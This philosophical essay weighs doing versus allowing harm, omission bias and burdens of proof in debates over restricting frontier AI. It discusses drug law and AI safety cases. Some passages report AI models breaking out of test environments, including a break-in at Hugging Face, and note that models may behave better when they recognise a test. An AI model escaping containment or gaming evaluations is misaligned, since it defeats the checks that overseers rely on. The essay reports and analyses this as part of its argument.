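Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between a safe programme, which would save 200 people, and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The safe programme was chosen by 72%. Another group chose between the same two options, described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. Under the safe programme 400 people would die, while the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the safe programme.

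*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) explains the difference between the two groups by their baselines. People who read about lives saved compared the outcomes with all 600 dying, so they saw each survivor as a gain. People who read about deaths compared the outcomes with everyone being alive, so they saw each death as a loss and gambled to avoid it. Wording affects experts too. The paper cites a study in which doctors' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer varied markedly depending on whether they read about survival or mortality.

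The philosophers Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have discussed whether results like these undermine the distinction between doing and allowing. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because we see a killing as a loss and a failure to rescue as a missed gain. If so, anyone who can change the starting point from which we judge losses and gains can change who seems to be doing harm.

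The starting point is easy to change in arguments about AI. Suppose a new model would lead to a cure in 2030, and a ban would delay the cure until 2032. Someone who counts on the cure in 2030 will think the ban takes two years of treatment away from patients, while someone who starts from today's medicine will think the patients miss a benefit they never had. Bostrom's heart patient involves a similar change, because a dangerous operation looks much better once we start from the fact that the patient is dying.

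The disease problem doesn't directly test the distinction between doing and allowing. Both programmes are attempts to save people, so nobody kills anyone in either version, and people's willingness to gamble changed between versions. Frances Kamm's story about the snakes is a better test, since everyone in it faces a loss and it still seems wrong to run over the man in the road.

Kamm also denies that wording decides the correct starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks we should ask what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except when something else would bring about the same harm. If the official does not intervene, the company trains its model and the patients may get their cure. If the company does nothing, its model never exists and cannot hurt anyone. So both the company and the official intervene on Kamm's test. A company that says its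 rivals would cause the same harm is claiming that its case falls under her exception.

Colombo objects that Kamm's answer satisfies only people who already accept a particular account of doing and allowing. Colombo still thinks the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm. It works well in ordinary cases and less well in unusual or vaguely described ones, and in some cases there may be no fact about whether the conduct is doing or allowing. Frontier AI is unusual, and "a ban" is vague until someone says which work it would stop.

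### When John knew about Tom

Two experiments in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) suggest that moral judgment influences whether people classify conduct as doing or allowing, as well as being influenced by it. People were more likely to describe behaviour as actively doing something, rather than passively allowing it, when they thought the behaviour was morally bad. Philosophers usually assume that we classify conduct first and then judge it.

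Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, found a similar effect while studying a different question. They recruited 240 Americans online and had each read one of eight short stories about a cart on a hill, adapted from Jonathan Bennett's example of a vehicle on a slope. In every story the cart injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom. In some versions John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily have behaved differently. In the others he doesn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

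When John knowingly removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, 19 of the 30 readers said he did harm rather than allowed it. When he removes the same rock in the same way but in ignorance, only 6 of 30 said so. Even when John simply pushes the cart, the number who said he did harm fell from 25 to 17 if he acted in ignorance.

When John knowingly fails to put a rock in the cart's way, he behaves disgracefully, but 27 of 30 readers still said he allowed the harm, so they were not just using "doing" to mean "wrong". Barry and colleagues also concede that John's foresight, rather than his guilt, may have changed how readers saw his part in the injury. If so, two people who disagree about whether AI companies can foresee a disaster might also disagree about whether the companies do harm, even if neither person dislikes them.

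Other results make it unlikely that the label merely expresses a moral verdict. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act to be wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. If people called an act a killing because they thought it was wrong, the two judgments should have changed together. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence for the more familiar idea that classification affects the verdict. In their view, the difference between acting and omitting affects moral judgment mainly by changing whom people see as the cause of the harm.

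Consent also seems to affect whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing. The blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care quotes research on how people describe doctors whose patients die. If the patient did not want to die, people said the doctor ended the patient's life, whether the doctor gave a lethal injection or withheld treatment. If the patient wanted to die, they tended to say the doctor enabled the death. Critics of AI companies often complain that nobody consented to the risk. That may be why they see building AI as doing harm, in which case the lack of consent and the doing of harm are not separate objections.

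### Counting the same complaint twice

Suppose Maria argues that building AI, rather than restricting it, is the act, that whoever acts needs a strong justification, and that AI companies have none. If she calls building the act because she thinks the companies are reckless, she has counted their recklessness twice. Paul makes the same mistake if he calls a ban killing because he thinks regulators are meddlers, and then objects to the ban because it kills.

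Maria and Paul may still be right. A juror who calls a poisoning a killing because it outrages her is still correct. But Maria's strong feeling that the companies are the ones acting isn't independent evidence against them. She needs to describe how the harm comes about without mentioning anyone's recklessness, as Quinn and Woollard try to do.

Maria can also check her judgment by changing the result and keeping the conduct the same. If she says the developer does harm when a customer attacks a hospital with its model, she should be willing to say the developer does good when another customer uses it to find a drug. She may not think the company deserves much praise, but its connection to the result is the same. Paul can ask himself whether he would say that officials who ban a model save lives if the ban prevents a disaster, or only that the disaster didn't happen.

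### A third label

Barry and colleagues set out to show that some conduct is neither doing nor allowing. In their second experiment, another 240 people read the same stories and could also choose "enabling harm". In a third, 240 more rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. The table gives two figures for each question, the first for the version where John knows what will happen and the second for the version where he doesn't.

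| What John does | "Doing harm", with two labels to choose from | "Enabling harm", with three labels | John should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.2, 4.9 |
| Leaves the cart to roll | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.3, 2.6 |
| Puts down a rock that stops Tom escaping | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.0, 2.6 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.9, 2.5 |

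Readers most often chose the label "enabling" for both stories in which John moves a rock, though by only one vote when he knowingly removes it. The compensation ratings also support a third category between doing and allowing. Readers treated people who knowingly enabled harm much like those who knowingly did it, and people who enabled harm in ignorance much like those who allowed it in ignorance.

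But when John pushes the cart without knowing about Tom, 16 of 30 readers also called that enabling. John starts the cart rolling and it hits Tom, which philosophers would consider a very clear case of doing harm. So some readers may have chosen "enabling" because it sounded less like an accusation. That makes the experiment weaker evidence for a third kind of conduct, though it doesn't explain why readers applied the label to the rock stories even when John knew.

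A ban on AI resembles the story in which John blocks Tom's escape. The disease corresponds to the cart, and the official who imposes the ban blocks the patient's way out. People might therefore call a ban enabling harm, rather than doing harm as its opponents allege, if researchers gave them that option. The compensation ratings are harder to apply to the official. She differs from the ignorant John because she knows that some patients may die. She also differs from the John who knows, because he could have left the rock alone without losing anything, while she believes that leaving AI alone could lead to many deaths.

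### Vaccines that kill

Psychologists call it omission bias when people prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all those deaths, but its side effects would kill some children. The students had to give the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory.

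Any vaccine death rate below 10 would save lives overall, but only about five students would accept a rate of 9 or more, and about twelve thought the government should tolerate no deaths from the vaccine at all. The vaccine's cost did not affect their answers. Their answers changed a good deal when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, with 47% accepting 9 deaths. So the students cared whether the vaccine would kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. The same question arose about the careful laboratory that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%.

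In another experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students both whether they would vaccinate their own child and whether they would support a law requiring vaccination. On average they would accept 5.5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 for their own child and 5.8 for the law, not a significant difference. When they learned that the vaccine was dangerous only to children with a certain chemical in their bodies, for which no test was available, the average for their own child fell to 3.2, even though the overall risk had not changed. Learning that only some children were vulnerable to the flu had no such effect. The students treated missing information as a reason against vaccinating but not against doing nothing. People on both sides of the AI dispute could easily do the same by focusing on what nobody knows about the policy they oppose.

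Ritov and Baron think the students made a mistake. They argue that if you can either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides who is in each group, everyone is safer if you kill the five, so everyone should want you to do it. MacAskill and Mogensen's ambulance also makes everyone safer, but many people would still object to it. So calling the students' judgment a "bias" assumes that the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't matter in such cases, which defenders of the distinction deny. Some of the students also said the government had no right to make anyone take a vaccine, which is an objection to compulsion rather than to acting.

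Other psychologists have questioned whether the effect exists outside vaccination, or even there. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed parents about whether they had vaccinated their children against whooping cough. Later researchers have taken the results to show that the bias affects real decisions, but the 200 questionnaires went to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, who were probably not typical parents. Connolly and Reb challenged the whole line of research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003). Critics say that asking people to name an acceptable number of deaths is a confusing way to find out whether they would vaccinate. They also suspect that the effect may disappear if each person sees only the action or only the omission.

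Jamison, Yay and Feldman published their plan in advance, then tested that suspicion with 313 Americans in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020). In one story, a tennis player knows that the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill before the final. In some versions he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Each participant read only one version, and those who read about the recommendation still judged the player's conduct more immoral than those who read about his silence did. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually regard as moderate.

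Like Smith and Jones in the bathroom, the tennis player has the same selfish motive whether he acts or not. But participants also thought he intended the harm more, and caused it more, when he recommended the dressing, so they may have been judging his intention and causal role rather than the fact that he acted. Participants thought he would feel slightly more regret if he had kept quiet, contrary to the study's prediction and to earlier research suggesting that people regret actions more.

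The distinction between doing and allowing can matter less when people compare policies side by side. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008), people judged policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage, or would allow the greater damage to happen. Their approval of doing damage depended partly on how strongly they believed in moral rules when they judged one policy alone, but only on the total damage when they saw both. The damage was to resources rather than people, so the same may not be true of AI. Still, readers of an article about the dangers of building AI, or about the deaths a ban would cause, usually judge one policy alone.

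If omission bias affects AI policy, which side it favours depends on the law. It favours restriction where companies need a licence, because an official who does nothing stops them, and it favours development where companies may train models unless someone forbids it. Officials might instead prefer to act, since Ritov and Baron report that people sometimes prefer action when the person deciding holds a position of responsibility.

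### Asking for the opposite change

Bostrom and Ord describe a related mistake, status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they describe, Californians chose among combinations of electricity price and reliability. One group had reliable service, and another had cheaper, less reliable service. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose to keep what they had, while fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

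Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant for people who think that changing some quantity would make things worse. We ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would make things better. Someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be harmful, for example, should say whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she must believe that intelligence is already at about the best level. *Reversal test*, a page on the Alignment Forum, quotes Bostrom and Ord's reason for doubting this: very few possible values can be best, so she should explain why the present one is among them.

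The pace of AI development is also a quantity, so we can apply the test to it. If a minister opposes halving the pace because patients would wait longer for medicines, we should ask whether she wants to double it. Andreessen would presumably say yes, so the test poses no problem for him. If she says no because that would be too dangerous, she needs to explain why the present pace happens to balance danger and delay so well. If a campaigner opposes new data centres on federal land because they would speed AI up, and also opposes slowing it down because patients would die, he has to explain the same coincidence. Competition, investors' hopes and the supply of chips have largely set the present pace, and there is no obvious reason why they would produce the best one.

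The minister could reasonably answer that a slower pace might be better in itself, but that reaching it could require inspections and prison sentences that would do more harm than the slower pace would prevent. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of meeting their challenge, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

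Bostrom and Ord apply the test to claims about consequences and mostly set moral constraints aside. It therefore can't refute the view that companies must not gamble with strangers' lives, or that governments must not forbid peaceful work, whatever pace of development would have the best consequences. Keeping AI as it is could also mean either leaving companies free to continue, which may soon change the world a great deal, or keeping the world as it is, which may require stopping them. Status quo bias could therefore make one person resist a ban and another resist the technology.

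### Testing the wording on AI

An experiment could test how much people's opinions of AI affect who they think is acting. Researchers would first ask people what they think of AI companies and regulation. A few weeks later, each person would read one story about a company, an official and a model that might kill people but might also lead to a medicine. The probabilities and the company's knowledge of the danger would be the same in every story.

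The researchers would vary three other things, making eight versions of the story. The company could either train the model unless the official forbade it or start only once she approved. The story could describe the results as lives saved or as deaths. The company could have a good or bad record in unrelated matters, such as paying its staff. Participants would first say whether the company and the official would each do, enable or allow harm, and then whether either would be acting wrongly.

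If people judge whether a company does or allows harm by how the harm comes about, supporters and opponents of AI should mostly agree about the same story, and the company's treatment of its staff shouldn't matter. If they judge by their opinions, the two groups will disagree, and more people will say that the company does harm when it treats its staff badly. Some participants should read the same story about a chemical plant instead of an AI model. If people who dislike AI say that the AI company does harm but that the chemical company allows it, their opinion of AI is probably the reason.

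The experiment would need nearly 400 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who say "doing". Barry and colleagues had 30 for each story, which was enough to show that John's knowledge changed how people saw the removal of a rock, but would probably be too few to detect a rise that small.

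## Who must justify what

Even if supporters and opponents of AI agreed that a developer does harm when its model breaks into a hospital's computers, they could still disagree about whether the developer may train another model. The developer might have good reasons to do so. If it needs such reasons, someone has to supply evidence for them, and the engineers need to know whether they can continue their work in the meantime.

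Criminal law separates the burden of justification, the burden of proof, and the default, which is what happens until somebody decides the case. A woman who kills an attacker needs a justification because she has killed someone, and self-defence is a good one. But in England and nearly every American state, she doesn't have to prove that she was defending herself. Once there is some evidence that she was, the prosecution has the burden of proving that she wasn't. A judge sets the default by deciding whether she waits for her trial at home or in jail.

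People arguing about AI often fail to separate who needs a justification, who must prove their case, and what should happen until they do. A critic says that a company is endangering everyone, so it must prove that its model is safe and stop work until it has. The company's defender says that the government is interfering with peaceful work, so it must prove that the work is dangerous and leave everyone alone until it has. Each starts from a claim about who needs a justification, and that claim could be right even if the conclusions about proof and about what to do in the meantime are wrong.

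### Evidence and delay

Suppose the developer does need to justify training its next model, and it says that the model is very unlikely to hurt anyone and will probably help researchers treat heart disease. If that is true, it may be reason enough. Who has to prove it depends partly on who has the evidence. The developer has the model, the test results and the records of what earlier models did, while a worried farmer has none of these. That is a reason to make the developer produce the evidence, even if it were only allowing harm. A nursing home should explain why a resident died, whether a nurse gave her the wrong pills or nobody noticed that she had stopped eating. Likewise, a government should produce the evidence that a ban would work abroad, because it knows better than anyone which foreign data centres it can detect.

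It also matters which mistake would be worse. A regulator who stops a harmless model for a month can allow it the next month, but if she permits a model that kills everyone, she can't correct the mistake. The delay can also do permanent harm, though, if a patient the model could have saved dies during that month. So she can't settle the matter just by saying that a ban is reversible.

Suppose the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the regulator takes three years to read the evidence. If the developer may train in the meantime, its model could be in wide use by the time the regulator decides it was too dangerous to build. If the developer has to wait, a slow regulator can impose a three-year ban without finding anything wrong. A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it.

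Some disagreements disappear once people state the default. One person wants a moratorium with exceptions for developers who prove that their models are safe. Another wants to license developers who prove the same thing. If both proposals forbid training without approval, they are the same rule, though "moratorium" sounds much harsher.

### The duties each side claims

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a short appeal that assigns both the burden of proof and the default. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. In its press release, the institute complained that companies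 were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

President Trump defended the opposite default on 29 September 2026. According to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI and praised the companies for policing themselves. He said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* reported that he also wanted to keep the American lead over China.

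Others who oppose a halt argue that AI helps sick people. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, describes doctors using AI to detect strokes and cancers early, and warns that a pause might delay or prevent such advances. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because it helps find treatments for diseases.

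| Duty | Whose duty it is | Who claims it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to endanger people | AI developers | Future of Life Institute | Negative |
| To obtain people's consent before endangering them | AI developers | Future of Life Institute | Negative |
| To protect people from dangerous models | The British government | Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights | Positive |
| To relieve disease | AI developers | OpenAI | Positive |
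| To leave developers free | The US government | Trump, in CityNews | Negative |
| To keep pace with rivals | The US government | Trump, in Mint | Positive |

The duty to obtain consent is a negative duty, because it forbids a developer from endangering people who haven't agreed. Asking people takes effort, which can make the duty look positive, but a developer that builds nothing dangerous doesn't need anyone's consent.

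Trump's remarks give rather weak support to the duty to leave developers free. His reasons were that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that America was ahead. But if engineers have a right to work without interference, they have it whether or not their technology is important or their country is winning. Andreessen's appeal to a willing buyer and a willing seller is a better argument for the same duty.

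His two reasons are also in tension. According to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), he said that the race would have no "second place" and that America was leading "by a lot". A country that is far ahead can stop for a few months more easily than one that is barely ahead. The R Street Institute makes the argument more carefully. It warns that a halt by one side could erode the advantages of democracies, and points out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons. That is a good reason to want a treaty with inspections, but it does not permit a country to endanger its own citizens.

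Foot thought that negative duties are usually harder to override than positive ones. Her ranking favours neither side here, because each can accuse the other of violating a negative duty. Critics say that developers endanger people, and the developers' defenders say that governments interfere with developers.

### Two arguments about who needs a reason

The case for making developers justify themselves goes like this:

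1. Building frontier AI exposes people to a risk of serious harm.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to the risk.
3. Anyone who exposes people to a risk of serious harm without their agreement must be able to justify it.
4. So developers must be able to justify building frontier AI.

The strength of the evidence for the first premise depends on the model and the harm. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for it for more capable general models, but not for everything people call AI. A small program that can only predict the shapes of proteins would endanger hardly anyone if it broke out of its test environment.

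It is hard to deny that most people haven't agreed to the development of frontier AI. When plex (2025) posted the appeal *Statement on Superintelligence* on an online forum, a commenter quoted a poll in which almost two thirds of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI before somebody had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A developer could reply that citizens have agreed through their governments, which have chosen to leave AI alone. But people in Peru don't vote for the American president, and Americans who voted for him may have done so because of other issues, such as taxes.

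The third premise requires only that there be a justification for putting people at risk of serious harm without asking them. Drivers impose such a risk, but they have a justification, so the premise doesn't rule out driving. This makes the premise easy to accept, and it also means the premise doesn't rule out developing a model if the risk is no greater than that of a bus.

The opposing argument is shorter:

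1. Restricting AI means using force, or the threat of it, to stop people doing work they have chosen.
2. Anyone who does that must be able to justify it.
3. So governments must be able to justify restricting AI.

A ban fits the first premise, and so does a licensing requirement if the police will shut down a company that trains without a licence. Some policies that slow AI down don't fit it, so their opponents need a different argument. A government that stops leasing federal land for data centres has withdrawn its help, and one that signs a voluntary accord with companies hasn't forced anyone to do anything.

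Robert Hale's account of property challenges the second premise because it means that governments constantly use or threaten force, for example to stop hungry people from eating other people's peanuts. But the premise still holds, for the same reason as the one about risk. A government can easily justify most laws against theft, just as drivers can justify driving. It needs better reasons to imprison an engineer for training a model, and better ones still if stopping her also blocks a rescue.

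### When both sides owe reasons

The two conclusions are compatible because one is about developers and the other is about governments, and neither argument excuses the other party. A critic who has shown that a company must justify its training run hasn't shown that a minister may shut it down without giving reasons.

If both conclusions hold, the developer owes an explanation to the people it endangers. It should tell the farmer how likely it thinks a disaster is, how it worked that out, and what he stands to gain. It should also explain why a less dangerous method, such as a narrower medical model, wouldn't bring most of the same benefits. The explanation has to justify building this model, this year, with these safeguards, and "AI helps find treatments for diseases" is only a reason to build AI of some kind.

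The government owes the engineer an explanation of why her work is dangerous enough to stop by force, and it owes the heart patient an explanation of what the delay will achieve. It should also say what would end the restriction. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its prohibition, including a scientific consensus, but leaves open how much agreement that would require and who would announce it.

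These explanations affect each other. If the developer shows that its model is almost certainly harmless, the government loses its main reason for a ban. If the developer can't show this, the government has a better case, but that case may still fail. Suppose the only way to enforce a worldwide ban were to bomb data centres and risk a nuclear war. The R Street Institute mentions an AI ethicist who proposed preparing for airstrikes despite that risk. Most people would say that a government may not go that far to prevent a small danger. In that case the developer should stop, but the government shouldn't force it to, just as the police shouldn't arrest a man for cheating on his wife even though he shouldn't do it.

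A company building frontier AI and a government restricting it might both be able to justify what they do. A farmer may be free to sell unpasteurised milk to neighbours who know the risk, and a council may still be free to ban its sale. So a company that successfully defends its present work hasn't shown that a government would be wrong to regulate it.

### What a year's delay would have to achieve

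A calculation shows how much can depend on whether building or banning is the act. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of them from the day it arrived, so that a worldwide ban lasting a year would cost 62 million lives. Suppose the ban would also give researchers time to make AI safer, and so reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people. Counting every death equally, the ban saves more lives than it costs if it reduces that chance by more than

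62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76%

So cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would justify the year, and cutting it from 5% to 4.5% would not.

Suppose that harm done counts ten times as much as harm allowed, as it did for Anna, who thought killing one person was as hard to justify as letting ten die. If building AI counts as doing harm, each death in the catastrophe counts as ten, and the ban needs to reduce the risk by only a tenth as much as it would if all deaths counted equally. If banning AI counts as doing harm, each patient's death counts as ten, and the ban needs to reduce the risk by ten times as much.

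| Whose conduct counts as doing harm | Reduction in risk at which a year's ban breaks even |
|---|---|
| Neither side's, or both sides' | 0.76 percentage points |
| The builders' | 0.08 percentage points |
| The banners' | 7.6 percentage points |

Whether banning or building counts as the doing changes the answer a hundredfold, even with the same number of patients and the same catastrophe. If banning is the doing, someone who thinks the total risk is 5% could never accept the ban, even if a year's work would remove the risk completely.

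The weight of ten is invented. No philosopher has measured how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it, and some would deny that any fixed number could express the difference. With a weight of two, the last two figures would be 0.38 and 1.5, only a fourfold gap. If a ban enables harm rather than doing it, its weight might lie between those for allowing and doing harm. With a weight of three for the ban and ten for building, the ban breaks even at 0.23 points.

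The figure of 62 million is an upper limit, because no technology would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, every figure in the table would fall to a tenth. The calculation also assumes that the whole world stops, and it leaves out people who are not yet born. Including them would make a ban easier to justify.

A developer and a government face different choices, though the calculation treats the labels as rival descriptions of one choice, as people in the dispute usually do. Both could use Anna's weight of ten. A developer deciding whether to stop compares the harm it would do by building with the harm it would allow by stopping, so it should stop for a year if that would cut the risk by at least 0.08 points. A government that counts its ban as doing harm, and a catastrophe as something it would only allow, should impose a year's ban only if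 that would cut the risk by at least 7.6 points. If a year would cut the risk by one point, the developer ought to stop but the government ought not to force it to, and neither would be mistaken about who is acting.

### The baby in the puddle

American accident law gives some weight to a similar distinction. A body of judges, lawyers and professors wrote the Restatement (Third) of Torts to summarize that law and guide the courts. Under section 7, people ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under section 37, they generally have no such duty when their conduct doesn't create such a risk, with exceptions for parents, for instance. A stranger who leaves a baby to drown in a puddle has behaved appallingly, but she usually has no legal duty to rescue it.

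Stapleton (2009), in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complains that a draft of the Restatement never defined "creating a risk". She infers from its examples that the phrase means an affirmative act that increases the total physical risk to other people, compared with the risk they would have faced without it. The examples include supplying a product, lending a car and giving someone a weapon. Under this definition, a developer that releases a model can create a risk even if a user chooses to do the damage.

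The developer also cannot escape by saying that its mistake was an omission. A driver who fails to brake has still created a risk by driving, and a developer that leaves out a safeguard has still created one by releasing the model. This holds even if the harm comes years later, as when someone gives a neighbour a tin of contaminated food that sits in the cupboard. People can even create a risk without knowing it. Stapleton's example is two people touching hands in 1609, when nobody knew this could spread infection. What they could have foreseen matters at a later stage, when a court asks whether they were careless.

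The comparison with "how things would have been" again allows the replaceability excuse, that someone else would have caused the same harm. The draft discusses whether customers of a shop in a dangerous neighbourhood would have been just as likely to meet a robber somewhere else. A developer could argue similarly that a rival's model would have exposed people to the same danger. That excuse failed for Franz and Hans, and if courts accepted it from every company, none would owe anyone any care.

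Read literally, the definition also covers some officials. An official who orders a hospital to switch off a tumour-detection system performs an affirmative act that increases patients' risk of dying. Patients who sued would probably lose because American governments are largely immune from lawsuits over their policy decisions, but that immunity doesn't mean the official created no risk.

A developer with a duty under section 7 only has to take reasonable care. Someone who sues normally bears the burden of proving that the company was careless and that this caused the injury, and the company can usually keep its model running until the court decides. This works tolerably well for car crashes but very badly for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

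Not all American courts accept the scheme either. Arizona's supreme court rejected it in a case about asbestos that workers may have carried home on their clothes, and held that the employer owed the public no duty to prevent this.

### A medicine that killed 107 people

The law on medicines puts the burden of proof on the company. Smith explains in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that before 1938, American companies could introduce new drugs without approval from any federal agency, and federal law did not hold distributors responsible for the drugs' safety. Then a company in Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a chemical relative of antifreeze. According to the FDA, it killed 107 people, many of them children. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they marketed it.

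Under the 1938 law, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically if the FDA did not act on it within a certain period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed the application, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more information, which restarted the review period. Congress changed the rule in 1962. The present text, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717, Approved June 25, 1938 (52 Stat. 1040)* (1938), forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect, so a company can't sell its drug if the FDA does not act. Under both rules, the company had to show that the drug was safe.

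Supporters of licences for AI often want something like modern drug law. Their opponents can point out that Congress acted only after a poisonous elixir had killed 107 people. The R Street Institute recommends roughly this approach for AI when it asks for rules that address "actual, rather than anticipated" problems. Waiting for the first disaster makes sense if it will be small enough for the survivors to change the law afterwards, as they did after the elixir.

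AI also differs from drugs in when it can endanger outsiders. A chemist who makes a poison in a locked laboratory endangers few people outside it, so the law can wait until a company wants to sell the drug or test it on people. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the burden of proof is to protect outsiders from such models, developers have to meet it much earlier.

### Making a case for safety

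In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies often meet such a burden with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that somebody would then stop the run before it hurt anyone. The developer would support each step with evidence, such as the results of testing whether the model can break out. A reader can then see which steps are weak, such as the first, which failed in July.

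On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not a model's release or its use inside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before it could move to the next stage of development or use.

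The guidelines also put the burden of proof on the people who want to train. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. If an urgent alarm goes off during training and nobody responds in time, the run pauses by default.

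But they only have to convince their own bosses, whose company loses money when training stops. An outside regulator may know less than OpenAI's chief scientist but would lose less by saying no. The Korea Times reported that Altman told an interviewer OpenAI needed "very confident safety cases" so that people would feel less anxious. A safety case can reassure people without being sound, which is a reason to let someone outside the company check it.

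Two months later Altman and Brockman proposed a similar burden for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their view that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their position is close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, although the same post calls it imperative to keep building. The two claims are consistent, just as a woman can believe that she must get her son to hospital and also that she must not drive there drunk. Unlike the Statement, however, OpenAI does not make public buy-in a condition.

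### Proving a negative

Opponents of rules that require developers to prove their models safe often object that no one can prove a negative. A developer can't prove that its model will never help anyone commit a murder, any more than a baker can prove that nobody will ever choke on his bread. These opponents argue that a law requiring such proof would in effect ban AI.

It is hard to prove that an AI system will never do something dangerous, but safety rules don't usually require that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and statistics can sometimes support such a claim. If a model completes 30,000 independent test runs without once trying to break out, its developer can be about 95% confident that it tries in fewer than one run in 10,000. Whether that is safe enough depends on how many runs there will be and what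 would happen if one went wrong.

The objection becomes more serious if the tests are a poor guide to real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and 30,000 clean runs would then be very little evidence that it is safe. Developers also can't run thousands of trials to measure the risk that a superintelligence would kill everybody. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. So a developer might be unable to show that its model is safe enough even if it is.

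That would frustrate the developer, but it isn't obviously a reason to drop the requirement. If engineers can't tell whether a new bridge will hold, the council should keep it closed, even though it may be sound. The council might still open it to people escaping a flood, who would otherwise drown. Patients with fatal diseases are in a similar position, except that a dangerous model could kill everyone else too.

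The strength of evidence required should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. The Statement asks for a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", but scientists disagree about so much else that they might never reach one, even about a safe system. Opponents of restriction can also set an impossible standard, such as requiring officials to prove a negative: that no developer could ever train a dangerous model safely. A minister who wants a one-year ban needs evidence that developers would use the year to make the next model safer, but she doesn't need to prove that the model would kill people.
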